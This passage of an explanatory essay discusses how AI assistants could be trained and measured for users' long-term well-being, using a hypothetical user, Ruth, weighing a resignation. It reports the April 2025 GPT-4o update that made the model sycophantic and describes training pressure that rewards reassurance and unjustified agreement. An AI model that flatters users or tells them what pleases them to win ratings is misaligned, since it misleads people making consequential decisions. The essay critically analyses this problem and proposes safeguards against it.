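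A workable middle option is to require a minimum clarity score rather than maximize clarity. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) raised a model's safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.65. Helpfulness started below this minimum, at −0.89, and ended at −0.63 on data the method hadn't seen. Dai and colleagues had earlier raised helpfulness while limiting harm, so developers can choose which quality to maximize and which to constrain.

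Ruth's company could train the assistant to raise knowledge and tradeoff scores as far as possible while keeping average clarity no lower than it was before training. The assistant would have to avoid leaving people more confused or distressed, but it would earn no reward for making them surer than they already were. The minimum for average clarity should be low enough to allow for users who ought to become less sure. Otherwise, training would reward the assistant for reassuring other users to make up for them.

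### What companies say they are aiming for

In August 2025, OpenAI published its goals for ChatGPT. The company said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe for the long term. OpenAI said that after the GPT-4o episode it changed how it uses feedback and began working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

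Completing the user's original task is a sensible goal when the user has a letter to write. It fits Ruth's case less well, because what she wants may change during the conversation. If she came for help writing a resignation letter and left to ask about unpaid leave, the conversation may have helped her even though it didn't complete the original task. Return visits are also ambiguous, since she might come back because the advice was good or because she can no longer decide anything alone.

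Anderson and colleagues would leave the ordinary assistant as it is and add an optional mode for people who want help with their lives. In that mode, the user would choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what she asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with her, and a "coach" challenges her when it matters. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of her goals or the evidence, and she could always overrule it.

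One proposal for training reflection assistants uses three kinds of signal. The one that needs the fewest resources scores each reply for behavior that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon. A second, which needs more, predicts the outcome from part of a conversation. The third needs the most and compares whole conversations by their later results. The proposal is for developers to combine these signals, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, and to repeat the same tests after every major update. Repeating tests would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, if the tests had included one for sycophancy.

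The two statements differ most over return visits. OpenAI takes them as a sign that its interests match its users', whereas Anderson and colleagues see retention targets as part of the pressure to please people. They are right that a company can't use retention to check for a problem that may itself increase retention. But they argue for their proposal without testing it, and they list greater clarity among the outcomes that training could favor. Even a delayed clarity rating would miss false beliefs that Ruth never has occasion to check.

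An opt-in mode that challenges people may also attract those least likely to need it. Ruth, tired and already leaning towards resigning, might well choose the concierge. The company could partly address this by having the ordinary assistant offer the other roles when someone describes a large, hard-to-reverse decision. Anderson and colleagues would also require the company to state what each mode is optimized for, so that Ruth could at least find out whether the assistant was trained on how people's lives were going months later or on the ratings they gave at the end of the evening.
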